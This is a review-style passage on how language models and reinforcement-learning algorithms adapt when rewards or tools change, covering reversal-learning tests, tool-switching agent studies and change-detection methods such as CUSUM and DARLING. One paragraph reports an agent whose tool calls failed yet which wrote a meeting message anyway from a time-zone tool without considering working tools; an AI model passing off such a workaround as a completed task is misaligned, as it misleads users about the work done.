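*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), a later study by the same three researchers, tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2, all since superseded by newer versions. On each trial, the model chooses one of two planets, E or V, and gains or loses 100 coins. The better planet can change because a hidden state sets the chances of winning on E and V to 80% and 20%, 50% and 50%, or 20% and 80%.

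The state changes once 7 of the model's last 10 choices match a target, or after 16 trials if that does not happen. The target is the better planet or, during a tie, the planet that was worse before the tie. On the *fixed* schedule, the states cycle from E being better, to a tie, to V being better. On the *random* schedule, the next state is equally likely to be either of the other two. Each model played 200 runs of 250 trials on each schedule.

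| | Schedule | Lose-shift rate | Perseveration length | Post-switch regret (coins) | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 0.035 | 19.63 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 0.038 | 27.39 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 0.235 | 7.24 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 0.210 | 10.05 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 0.241 | 7.34 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 0.209 | 10.90 | 369 | 131 |
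| Humans | Not stated | 0.495 | 2.87 | 354 | 137 |

All three models repeated their choice after more than 93% of wins. They changed planets after at most 24% of losses, about half the human rate.

The win totals are weaker than they look. In every state the two win chances average 50%, so choosing at random wins 125 times on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than that on both schedules, and GPT-5.2 did worse on the fixed one. An agent that always knew the hidden state could win about 175 times. The rule "stay after a win, switch after a loss" would win about 147 times, more than any of the models or the humans. When one planet is better and the state does not change, this rule has an 80% chance of choosing the better planet next, whichever it chose last. An agent that ignores losses therefore misses many wins here, even though a single loss is weak evidence of a change.

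The regret figures show how often the models were wrong. A wrong choice lowers the chance of winning by 0.6, which Wang and colleagues count as 60 coins, although the expected loss is 120 coins because a win and a loss differ by 200. At 60 coins per wrong choice, DeepSeek-V3.2's regret of 812 coins on the fixed schedule corresponds to about 13.5 wrong choices in a stretch of at most 16 trials.

DeepSeek-V3.2 won 84 times, fewer than persistence alone would explain. An agent that chose E on every trial would win roughly 110 times, because it would be right whenever E was better. DeepSeek-V3.2's rare switches must therefore often have come at the wrong moment, perhaps just before the planet it had finally chosen became the worse one.

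### What the fitted learning rates mean

Wang and colleagues also fitted the choices with a simple value-learning model that has separate learning rates for wins and losses. The language models' parameters never changed, so these rates only summarise how strongly past outcomes affected later choices.

On the fixed schedule, the fitted learning rate for losses was 0.026 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.117 for GPT-5.2, 0.260 for Gemini-3-Flash and 0.755 for humans. If an option starts with a learned value of +1 and then only produces losses, its value turns negative after 27 losses at DeepSeek-V3.2's rate, 6 at GPT-5.2's, 3 at Gemini-3-Flash's and 1 at the human rate. The fits also suggest that the language models followed small differences in value more strictly than humans did, which would slow switching further.

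However, the explanation for each language model's rigidity depends on which learning model is fitted to its choices. In the simple version, Gemini-3-Flash learned about equally from wins and losses, with learning rates of 0.250 and 0.260. Wang and colleagues also fitted a version in which each outcome moves the value of the unchosen planet in the opposite direction. In that version, Gemini-3-Flash appeared to learn more from wins (0.369) than from losses (0.139).

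This opposite update lowers the alternative's value after a win and raises it after a loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that it makes agents rigid by suppressing the alternative, but that applies only after wins. After a loss, the update should help the agent switch. The net effect depends on how strongly the agent learns from wins and from losses.

### Perseveration counts longer than the task allows

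DeepSeek-V3.2's mean perseveration lengths, 19.63 and 27.39 trials, exceed the 16-trial maximum for a state. This is possible because Wang and colleagues count perseveration until the model chooses the other planet, even if the count continues into later states. Their formula for regret, by contrast, stops at the end of the current state.

Because the count continues after the state changes again, a few very long counts can dominate the average. An agent that chose E throughout a fixed-schedule run would have a perseveration length of more than 220 at the first reversal, even though E would become the better planet again several times during that count. If the count stopped at the next change of state, the length would be 16.

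The random schedule can also move from "E is better" to a tie and back to "E is better", which the fixed schedule never does. E is then both the previous best planet and the current one, so the formula counts every correct choice of E as perseveration. After any state with a better planet, the next such state favours the same planet with probability ½ × ½, or one in four.

These returns could explain how the random schedule raised both perseveration and total wins. If Gemini-3-Flash persisted for 7.24 choices after true reversals on both schedules, an average of about 18 after returns would raise its overall average to 10.05. This is plausible because a model that stays with the right planet makes at least seven correct choices before the state changes, and the count continues after the change. Keeping the old choice also adds no regret after a return. If it added as much regret after true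 reversals as on the other schedule, average regret would fall by a quarter. The observed falls were 21% for Gemini-3-Flash and 20% for GPT-5.2.

DeepSeek-V3.2's regret fell by 43%, which returns alone do not explain. The model switched at bad times on the fixed schedule, and the irregular order may also have disrupted that pattern.

Wang and colleagues conclude that unpredictability made the models commit more strongly to their choices, but the perseveration lengths are poor evidence for this. The lose-shift rates, calculated only within a single state, fell slightly for Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 and rose slightly for DeepSeek-V3.2. A recount that excluded returns and stopped at the end of each state would resolve the question.

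The instructions stated that the better planet might change several times, so the models did not have to discover that change was possible. They had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out any reasoning. The comparison with humans is also loose. Wang and colleagues took their human data from other research and cite *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* by Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), who tested people online to see whether fitted learning rates stay stable over five weeks. The results list no schedule for the human data, so it is unclear how closely the two tasks matched.

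### Why models did well at card sorting

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models, all since superseded, with 120 people over 64 rounds of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a hidden sorting rule changes without notice. The rule changed after eight correct answers in a row, and all participants knew that it could change. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well.

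*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a version with images, and concluded that such models approach human performance at switching rules.

The difference from the planet task is probably due to the feedback. In card sorting, a correct match always earns a reward and an incorrect one never does, so a single failure after eight successes shows that the rule has changed. In the planet task, choosing the better planet leads to a loss 20% of the time even when nothing has changed, so a model has to judge whether several losses are bad luck or a reversal.

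Li and colleagues also found that most of the models made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people did the opposite. Near-perfect play produces the same pattern as the models, so the pattern need not indicate rigidity. After an unannounced change, even an ideal player makes one error with the old rule. It then has to guess between the two remaining rules, which adds half an error on average if each card matches only one rule. An ideal player therefore makes twice as many perseverative errors as other errors.

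Performance was less consistent when the feedback was noisy or the task was less familiar. In *Reflection-Bench* (2024), the reward probabilities of two options reversed after trial 20. The five models with scores below 50 failed to adapt, while most of the others used the win-stay, lose-shift rule. In another task, the rewards alternated between two options every two trials, and no model detected the pattern in 20 blocks.

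In *Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?* (2024), the rules of a simulated chemistry game changed without notice halfway through 20 trials. GPT-4o's steady improvement before the change did not predict how well it would learn the new rules. Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 struggled to adapt without aids in their prompts, such as summaries of past trials. With suitable aids, some of the models could adapt.

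Training a model to predict human choices can make it less flexible. Centaur is Meta's Llama 3.1 further trained on human choices from 160 experiments. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had it make its own choices between an option that paid off 80% of the time and one that paid off 20%, and swapped the odds at trial 50. Centaur shifted to the new better option less than the original Llama did, and in some runs it never switched. It also made many more perseverative errors than people did in a card-sorting task.

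However, Centaur was better than the original Llama at predicting the next choice of a learner that did adapt. Namazova and colleagues use a simple model that repeats the last choice most of the time to explain how this can happen. An adaptive learner also repeats itself on most trials, so the repetition model predicts nearly all of the learner's choices except the switch. But when the repetition model generates its own choices, it never adapts. A rule like this could therefore score well in training on next-choice prediction and still fail after a reversal.

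### Tools that silently stop working

Tool-using agents face a more practical version of the problem. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents three groups of five tools for finding meeting times. All 15 tools did the same job, but only one group worked at any moment, and the others returned a bare failure signal. The agents ran inside Hermes Agent, a *harness* (a program that gives a model its tools and keeps the session's history), and had access to the full history throughout.

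Group A works for the first 15 of 90 turns, and group B works for the next 25. After turn 40, Ye copies the session into three branches. In the first, group A works again. In the second, group C works for the first time. In the third, group B keeps working, as a no-shift control that many tests lack. After turn 65, the control ends and the other two branches each split again in the same way. Ye ran this design 16 times for each of four models.

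Ye's accuracy score multiplies an agent's *target shares* from every period after a change or possible change. The target share is the fraction of the agent's calls in one period that go to the working group. The score therefore penalises an agent that also calls other groups, even if it completes every task. For example, an agent that calls the working group and one broken group on every turn has a target share of ½ in each period, so its accuracy is ¼ after two periods and ⅛ after three.

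For the branches that start after turn 40, the table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the share of turns on which the agent completed the task.

| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 (98%) | 0.27 (100%) | 0.14 (87%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.82 (94%) | 0.41 (75%) | 0.38 (66%) |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.22 (100%) | 0.31 (99%) | 0.06 (60%) |
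| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.64 (80%) | 0.45 (74%) | 0.15 (39%) |

When group C started working, GPT-5.5 completed far more tasks than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although its lower accuracy makes it appear less flexible. It kept calling several groups, usually including the right one. Its low accuracy had little to do with the return to group A, because it scored almost the same in the control branch, where nothing changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy after either change was only about half its accuracy in the control.

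An error counts as perseveration only if the agent had settled on the old group. Ye considers an agent settled if at least 80% of its calls went to group B in the last five turns before the change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had settled in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite in 10. On turns when these settled agents missed group C, they went back to group B 100% and 93% of the time, respectively. GPT-5.5 had settled in only two runs, so it seldom had a single habit to break.

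MiMo-V2.5 favoured group A, the tools that had worked first. When group A worked again, it received 82% of the model's calls. When group B kept working, it received only 40%, although it had been the only working group for the previous 25 turns. This resembles an early strategy persisting after it stopped working, but the names or descriptions of group A's tools may have caused the preference instead. Ye ruled out this explanation for GPT-5.5 by changing which tools played which role, but did not repeat the check for MiMo-V2.5.

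In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept calling group A long after the group had stopped working. When the calls failed, it took possible meeting times from a time-zone tool and wrote the message anyway. In its written reasoning, it noted that all the calls had failed but never considered another group. The agent received feedback on each tool call but not on whether it had completed the turn, so the workaround may have seemed good enough to it.

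Clearer error messages did not help. Ye replaced the bare failure signal with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable. On a schedule that ran from A to B to C and back to A, GPT-5.5's accuracy was 0.06 with the old signal and 0.05 with the new message. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy differed by 0.02 between the two. These comparisons used four or five runs with the new message, but they suggest that unclear feedback was not the main problem.

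Ye also ran three of the models four times each in a different harness, and each model kept its characteristic pattern. In six runs with Claude Opus 4.8, the agent completed 99% of turns after the change to group C, again by calling several groups. When group A returned, 97% of the agent's calls went to group A.

### A prompt that prescribes switching

Ye then added to the prompt an instruction to keep using the tool that last succeeded, change to another group as soon as it fails, and avoid mixing groups in the same turn. Each model ran eight times with this prompt.

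| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, added instruction | Turns that missed group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% → 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% → 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% → 44% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% → 52% |

GPT-5.5's large gain overstates how much better it became at adapting. The accuracy score penalises mixing groups, so an agent can raise its score just by obeying the instruction not to mix them, and GPT-5.5 had already called the right group on most turns. More of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain reflects better adaptation, because it had previously missed group C on about a third of turns and no longer did so.

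The result shows that both models could carry out a switching strategy when given one, so their earlier behaviour was not due to an inability to use the feedback. MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite received the same instruction and mostly failed to follow it. Ye suggests that such models may need stronger prompts, outside control or further training.

The prompt's description of the tools also affects how many groups agents call. In two other settings, Ye presented the groups either as parts of one service or as rival providers. The rival description led agents to call fewer groups per turn in 53 of 64 matched pairs. In a cloud-storage task, GPT-5.5 went from calling all five groups per turn to about one. Calling several groups may therefore be a reasonable response to tools that seem to complement each other. It also protects against failures, but requires extra calls.

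### Noticing a change and acting on it

Later tests show more precisely where agents fail to adapt. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied agents that type commands into a computer terminal. Their automated system takes a successful solution to a task, finds an assumption it depends on, such as permission to write to a certain folder, and changes the environment to make that assumption false. The goal stays the same and the task can still be solved. This changes the environment's dynamics rather than reversing its rewards, and the old strategy comes from the model's training rather than from success earlier in the session.

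Across seven models, the average success rate on the main set of 140 task pairs fell from 84.1% on the original tasks to 53.4% on the changed ones. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. Models that did better on the original tasks did not always do better on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash started lower, at 89.4%, but fell only to 74.2%.

Part of the drop may occur because the changed tasks need more work. To estimate how much came from not knowing about the change, Singh and colleagues told the agents what had changed, but not how to deal with it. This recovered 72% of the lost performance on average.

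Agents often noticed the change without being told. Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label each step of the agents' work. By these labels, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised a change in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 47.1%. Weaker agents more often retried the approach that had failed. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage, because the researchers built the changes from its solutions and kept only the changed tasks it solved at least once.

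More reasoning helped some models. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate on the changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and narrowed the gap between its success rates on the original and changed tasks. Kimi-2.6 did best on the changed tasks at medium effort. Tests with one-letter answers, such as the planet task, may therefore understate what some models can do.

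Software changes like these are common, but there appear to be no published measurements of how often deployed agents keep using an old strategy after such a change, and the evidence comes from constructed tests.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, includes models from the GPT-6 family. It gives agents a series of cases, such as medical or financial ones, and four possible actions of increasing strength. A hidden rule determines the best action based on a few of the case's features. Agents can test cases of their own before they decide. Partway through, without notice, the benchmark replaces one relevant feature with another and reverses the effect of a third.

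On a scale where random choice scores 0% and perfect choice 100%, Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Sol 61.9% and GPT-6 Luna 35.1%. Six of the eight models performed well enough before the change for a drop to show. Their scores fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch of cases after the change and were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level by the last two batches.

Memory had a large effect on scores. In the standard version, agents can look back at the results of their own tests and the rewards they earned, but not at completed cases. When Wang, Lai and colleagues left the completed cases visible, scores rose by an average of 9.4 points, more than the 6.2 points gained from removing the rule change. But Qwen3.8-27B did worse with the extra history. It also tested fewer cases itself, so it may have relied on examples that followed the old rule.

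When Wang, Lai and colleagues required agents to test a minimum number of cases, the average number of distinct tests rose from 34 to 54, but scores fell by 2 points. The researchers suspect that the agents chose uninformative tests, although they did not measure this directly.

The agents also had to describe the rule before and after the change. In 36% of the episodes where the two descriptions could be compared, they were identical. Agents were better at noticing that a feature had been replaced than that its effect had been reversed. In 17.7% of episodes they identified the replacement but missed the reversal, and in 4.1% they did the opposite. This fits the idea that an established belief is hard to overturn, but reversals are also harder to get credit for, because the agent must know the direction of the effect both before and after the change.

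## Methods that detect a change in reward

Several language models in the last section kept making an old choice despite repeated failures. A learning algorithm can guard against this by forgetting old rewards at a steady rate, or by testing for a change and reacting only when it detects one. Much of the theory concerns *bandits*, tasks with a single state and several actions, each with its own chance of reward.

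### Forgetting at a fixed rate

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed two ways to forget. A *discounted average* gives a reward from *k* trials ago a weight of γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. At trial *t*, an action's estimate is

Σ γᵗ⁻ˢ *r*ₛ ÷ Σ γᵗ⁻ˢ,

where both sums run over the trials *s* on which the agent took that action. A *sliding-window average* is the plain average of the action's rewards over the last τ trials and ignores everything older.

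Suppose an action's win chance falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the agent takes that action on every trial. The average over the last τ trials reaches the halfway point of 0.5 after about τ/2 trials. When the win chance is stable, the average fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.4/√τ, so halving this fluctuation quadruples the delay. A window of 10 trials takes about 5 trials to reach the halfway point and fluctuates by about 0.13, while a window of 100 takes about 50 trials and fluctuates by 0.04.

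After many trials, a discounted average with γ = 0.9 behaves like the earlier constant-step estimate with α = 0.1. When the reward changes, it gets halfway to the new value sooner than an equally noisy average of the last 19 trials, which takes 10 trials. But 19 trials after the change, 14% of the original error remains in the discounted average and none of it in the 19-trial average.

Garivier and Moulines used these averages in an *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule, which chooses the action with the highest sum of estimated reward and uncertainty bonus. For the sliding window, the bonus is

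*B* √(ξ ln min(*t*, τ) ÷ *N*),

where *B* is the largest possible reward, ξ is a constant and *N* is the number of times the agent took the action within the window. As old trials drop out, *N* shrinks and the bonus grows, so the agent eventually retries actions it has neglected.

In a simulation of 10,000 trials with three actions, the third action's win chance rose from 0.4 to 0.9 at trial 3,000 and fell back to 0.4 at trial 5,000, while the best alternative stayed at 0.5. Standard UCB, which never forgets old rewards, reacted quickly to the rise because it had rarely tried the third action, so that action's exploration bonus was still large. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the best action, while both forgetting rules wasted much less time.

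The right window depends on how often rewards change. Garivier and Moulines proved that the expected number of times the agent wrongly takes a given action in *T* trials with Υ changes is at most

*C* *T* ln τ ÷ τ + τΥ + ln² τ,

where *C* depends mainly on the gap between the rewards. A longer window reduces the first term, which reflects noise, but increases the second, which reflects delay. With two changes in 10,000 trials and rewards between 0 and 1, their formula for the window gives about 430 trials. An agent that doesn't know the number of changes cannot calculate this. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) shows that even if rewards change at most once, no window length achieves the slowest possible growth in regret. Sliding windows are still useful in practice. *Agent57* (2020), which describes an agent that plays Atari games, uses a simplified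 version because standard UCB cannot follow changing rewards.

### The cumulative-sum test

The *cumulative-sum* test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up the evidence that a change has occurred. In the example above, a loss is four times as likely after the change as before it (0.8 against 0.2), and a win is four times as likely before. Each loss therefore adds ln 4, or 1.386, to a score, and each win subtracts the same amount, but the score never falls below zero:

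*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ ± 1.386).

The agent declares a change when the score reaches a threshold. The score cannot fall below zero, because a long run of wins would otherwise build up a large negative score that later losses would first have to cancel, much as in a plain average.

A threshold of 5 requires four net losses, since three add up to only 4.16. After the change, losses outnumber wins by 0.6 per trial on average, so the mean delay is at most 4 ÷ 0.6, or about 6.7 trials. The exact mean is 6.1 trials if the score starts at zero, because the floor cancels the effect of some wins. If nothing changes, the mean time to a false alarm is exactly 560 trials, compared with a standard lower bound of e⁵, or about 148.

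| Threshold | Net losses needed | Mean delay (trials) | Mean time to a false alarm (trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 135 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.1 | 560 |
| 8 | 6 | 9.4 | 9,090 |
| 10 | 8 | 12.8 | 145,620 |

Raising the threshold by one net loss adds at most 1.7 trials of delay and cuts the false alarm rate to a quarter or less. With two actions, a threshold of 1 means staying after a win and switching after a loss. This rule works well in the two-planet task, where no state lasts more than 16 trials and a delay of 12.8 trials would take up most of even the longest state. The higher threshold is better if the win chance changes only once in 10,000 trials.

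### When the win chances are unknown

This version of CUSUM requires knowing the chance of a win before and after the change. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Liu, Lee and Shroff, 2017) replaces these with the average of an action's first *M* rewards, *û*, and a tolerance, ε. After each trial, one score adds (reward − *û* − ε) to detect improvements, and another adds (*û* − reward − ε) to detect declines. Neither score can fall below zero, and either can raise the alarm. If *û* is 0.8 and ε is 0.1, each loss adds 0.7 to the second score and each win subtracts 0.3. If the chance of a win then falls to 0.2, that score rises by 0.5 per trial on average.

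Liu and colleagues compared CUSUM with discounting and sliding windows on records of which news articles visitors to Yahoo's front page clicked. They fitted a curve of the form *atᵇ* + *c* to each method's regret. An exponent *b* of 1 means the method loses reward at a constant rate, and a lower one means its losses slow down. With five articles, the exponent was 0.69 for CUSUM and 1 for the other two methods. With 100 articles, CUSUM's exponent rose to 0.85, while the others stayed at 1. The researchers tuned the methods knowing how many changes to expect, and chose ε and *M* from prior knowledge of the data, so an agent without that knowledge would probably do worse.

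*Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) uses a *generalised likelihood ratio* test, which doesn't require knowing the win chances or setting a tolerance. The test splits an action's sequence of rewards in two at each possible point and measures how much better two win chances, one for each part, explain the rewards than a single one does. It raises an alarm if the largest improvement exceeds a threshold. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) sets this threshold at 1.5 ln *n* + ln(1/δ), where *n* is the number of rewards and δ is the intended chance of a false alarm.

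Suppose an action wins 80 of its first 100 trials, and then its win chance drops to 0.2. With δ = 0.01, the test needs about 18 more trials to detect the drop if wins and losses arrive in the expected proportions. This is three times CUSUM's mean delay at a threshold of 5. The test takes longer partly because it must estimate both win chances and partly because its threshold is stricter.

*Bayesian change-point detection* calculates probabilities for the *run length*, the number of trials since the last change. In *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), Mellor and Shapiro combine it with Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. After each reward *x*, the updated weight of run length *r* is

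Σ over *r*′ of *P*(*r* | *r*′) × *P*(*x* | *r*′, earlier rewards) × previous weight of *r*′.

The first factor is the switching rate. If that rate is 1%, the run length resets to zero with probability 1% and otherwise grows by one. The second factor is the probability of the new reward, given the rewards since the last supposed change.

A simpler calculation shows how much the switching rate matters. Suppose the agent knows that the win chance starts at 0.8 and may fall once to 0.2. If the fall has a 1% chance per trial, the probability of a change is 52% after a long run of wins followed by three losses, and 82% after a fourth loss. If the fall has a 10% chance per trial, the probability reaches 76% after only two losses. An agent that assumes the wrong switching rate will therefore react too early or too late.

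### Context detection in sequential tasks

In a task with many states, a detector can monitor how well a learned model predicts what happens next. *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) proposed storing a separate model for each *context*, a period in which the rules stay the same. The agent uses whichever model currently predicts best, and creates a new one if none predicts well enough. When an old context returns, the agent can reuse the stored model instead of relearning the rules. A stored model also supplies the probabilities that CUSUM needs, so a return to a known context should be easier to detect than a change to a new one. The main risk is setting the wrong standard for a good prediction, because too strict a standard will create unnecessary models in response to noise, and too lax a standard will blend two sets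 of rules in a single model.

A later method, from *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (2021), applies CUSUM to the predictions of several models and switches context when CUSUM signals a change.

A change in reward can cause prediction errors without changing the best behaviour. In Torrey (2011), *Lightweight Adaptation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated courier earned 10 for each package it delivered until Torrey cut the reward to 5. The best route stayed the same, but the courier's performance collapsed, and a new agent learned the task faster than the old one recovered. After each delivery, the courier lowered its estimate of the value of the route it had just taken. Other routes then looked better because their estimates still reflected the old reward, and correcting them all took many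 episodes.

One of Torrey's remedies includes a test of old knowledge. After a change, the agent follows its old model's recommendations until one of them has failed twice, then ignores the rest. A recommendation fails only if the model's predictions of the next state and the reward are both wrong. This requirement prevents the agent from discarding useful knowledge over a harmless surprise. However, the test would miss a pure reward reversal, in which the next state is what the model predicts.

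Yang's Changepoint-Aware World Models have a similar blind spot. Yang applied CUSUM to a DreamerV3 agent's errors in predicting how its internal state would change. These errors also shift as the agent learns, so a fixed baseline would cause false alarms. Yang instead measured how many standard deviations each error was from the moving average of 100 earlier readings. The method subtracted 0.5 from this value, added the result to a running score, and raised an alarm when the score exceeded 8.

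In three runs of a simulated walking task, a detector flagged a doubling of gravity 200 to 1,000 frames after it happened, with no earlier false alarms. The detector took one reading every 100 frames, so it needed about 2 to 10 readings. But a reward reversal does not change the physics of the task, so the agent would have to monitor its errors in predicting reward to detect one.

### Guarantees without advance knowledge

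Most of these methods need a parameter set to match the frequency or size of the changes. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, proposed MASTER to remove this requirement. It schedules several copies of an ordinary learner partly at random, for periods of different lengths. At each step it follows the scheduled copy with the shortest period and pauses the others.

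The copies also produce optimistic estimates of the best available reward. If a copy earns clearly more than the lowest of these estimates, some option must have improved. If the agent's average reward falls clearly short of the estimates, something must have got worse. In either case, the whole procedure restarts. Wei and Luo use several copies because a single learner rarely tries options that used to be poor, so it could miss an improvement in them.

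Wei and Luo stated that, apart from logarithmic factors, regret over *T* rounds grows no faster than the smaller of √(*LT*) and Δ¹ᐟ³*T*²ᐟ³ + √*T*. Here *L* is one more than the number of changes, and Δ is their total size.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, proved that MASTER's tests cannot raise an alarm in runs shorter than 1.24 billion steps. They also showed that MASTER's regret bound exceeds the worst possible regret in runs of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ steps. In their simulations of 100,000 steps with five actions, MASTER never raised an alarm. With ten evenly spaced changes of moderate size, the method of Besson and colleagues raised 8.3 alarms on average.

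In *DARLING*, the same researchers report an error in the proof. At a key point, the proof assumes that the random schedule of copies is independent of when a block of steps ends, but an alarm from one of those copies can end the block. They know of no way to repair the proof, so the guarantee should not be treated as established.

DARLING separates learning from detecting changes. At regular intervals, it runs a *probing episode* of random actions and uses the results only to test for changes. It keeps a separate record of rewards for each combination of state, action and step, and similar records of which state comes next. If it detects a change in any record, it restarts the learner.

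The guarantee covers tasks with *S* states, *A* actions, *H* steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, in which rewards or dynamics change abruptly *N* times over *T* episodes. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than √(*SAH*³*NT*) under these conditions:

- Random actions reach every state at every step with at least some fixed positive probability.
- Changes are far enough apart for the detector to collect the samples it needs before and after each one.
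- The number of samples it needs grows only logarithmically with *T*, even when the chances of false and late alarms are each *T*⁻ᵞ, with γ above 1.
- Without changes, the underlying learner's regret grows no faster than √(*SAH*³*T*).
- Before the first alarm, the share of probing episodes is √(*SAH*) ÷ (2√*T* ln² *T*). After *k* alarms, it is √(*k* + 1) times as large.

DARLING needs to know *T*, but not *N* or when the changes happen. Gerogiannis and colleagues also proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can achieve slower growth in the worst case.

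The probing formula implies that the guarantee matters mainly in very long runs. In a task with 20 states, 4 actions, 20 steps per episode and 50,000 episodes, DARLING would probe about once every 1,300 episodes, or 38 times in total, unless an alarm increased the rate. Each step has 80 state-action pairs, so each pair would get about half a sample on average, which is too little for any test.

Even so, Gerogiannis and colleagues found that DARLING earned more reward than its competitors on all ten of their benchmarks, almost all of which violated the guarantee's conditions. The benchmarks ran for 50,000 episodes, with up to 659 changes on average. But total reward also depends on the underlying learner, so this comparison does not show how much the detector contributed.

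### Changes in actions the agent no longer tries

If the reward for an abandoned action improves, the agent's records contain no sign of it, which is the exploration trap described earlier. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) distinguishes this failure from one caused by a weak statistical test. A better test would not help, because the agent has to try the action again to obtain any evidence.

Garivier and Moulines proved that policies with low regret in a stable task are especially vulnerable to changes in reward. Under mild conditions, a policy's regret in a stable task, multiplied by its average regret when an inferior action becomes the best one for a period at a random time, is at least *C* × *T*, where *C* depends on the rewards. Halving the first regret therefore doubles the minimum for the second, and no policy can keep both below √(*CT*). Standard UCB's regret grows only with ln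 *T* in a stable task, so its average regret in the changing task must grow at least as fast as *T*/ln *T*.

Liu and colleagues have the agent choose an action at random on a fixed share of trials, so that it keeps sampling actions it would otherwise neglect. Suppose there are two actions, the share is 10%, and the neglected action's win chance rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent tries that action about once every 20 trials, so a CUSUM test that needs 6.1 samples detects the change after about 122 trials. The random choices also make the agent pick the worse action on some trials, even when nothing changes.

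Forced exploration is not always worthwhile. In simulations of moderate changes by Gerogiannis and colleagues, likelihood ratio detectors without forced exploration had lower regret than Besson and colleagues' method, which uses it, presumably because UCB already explored enough. Small changes were much harder to detect. When the worst action became the best by at most 0.05, Besson and colleagues' method raised an average of only 1.2 alarms for ten changes.

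*Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another approach, Reactive Exploration, in which an agent explores again once it recognises a change. This can speed up recovery, but the agent needs a separate method to detect the change first.

### Noise, drift and the agent's own learning

Noisy rewards make detection much slower. If the win chance falls from 0.55 to 0.45 instead of from 0.8 to 0.2, CUSUM needs a threshold of 13 net losses to keep false alarms about 560 trials apart, and the mean delay rises from 6 trials to 88. If the agent receives only one such outcome per 50-step episode, that delay is 4,400 steps.

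Gradual drift may never produce a jump large enough for a test to detect. The guarantee from Liu and colleagues assumes that every change is at least 3ε, and Yang's moving baseline can adjust to a slow change in the world as well as to the agent's own progress, so the change can be missed. Forgetting is better suited to drift. In another simulation by Garivier and Moulines, where one action's win chance moved smoothly between 0.1 and 0.9, both forgetting rules tracked the cycle but standard UCB did not. DARLING also did well on drifting versions of its benchmarks, so detectors can sometimes handle drift. However, if rewards keep changing by at least a fixed amount at every step, even the best possible regret grows in proportion to *T*.

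Detectors that monitor reward can also raise an alarm when the agent's own learning has changed the reward and the rules are the same. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) monitors a stream of rewards and treats an alarm as a reason for caution about past experience, leaving the response to a separate step. This caution is sensible because rewards in a sequential task depend on the agent's policy as well as on the rules. In Tree Gridworld, for example, reward collapsed because the agent had become good at chopping trees. A detector would probably have raised an alarm although the rules had not changed, and an agent restarted in response could have gone through the same collapse again.

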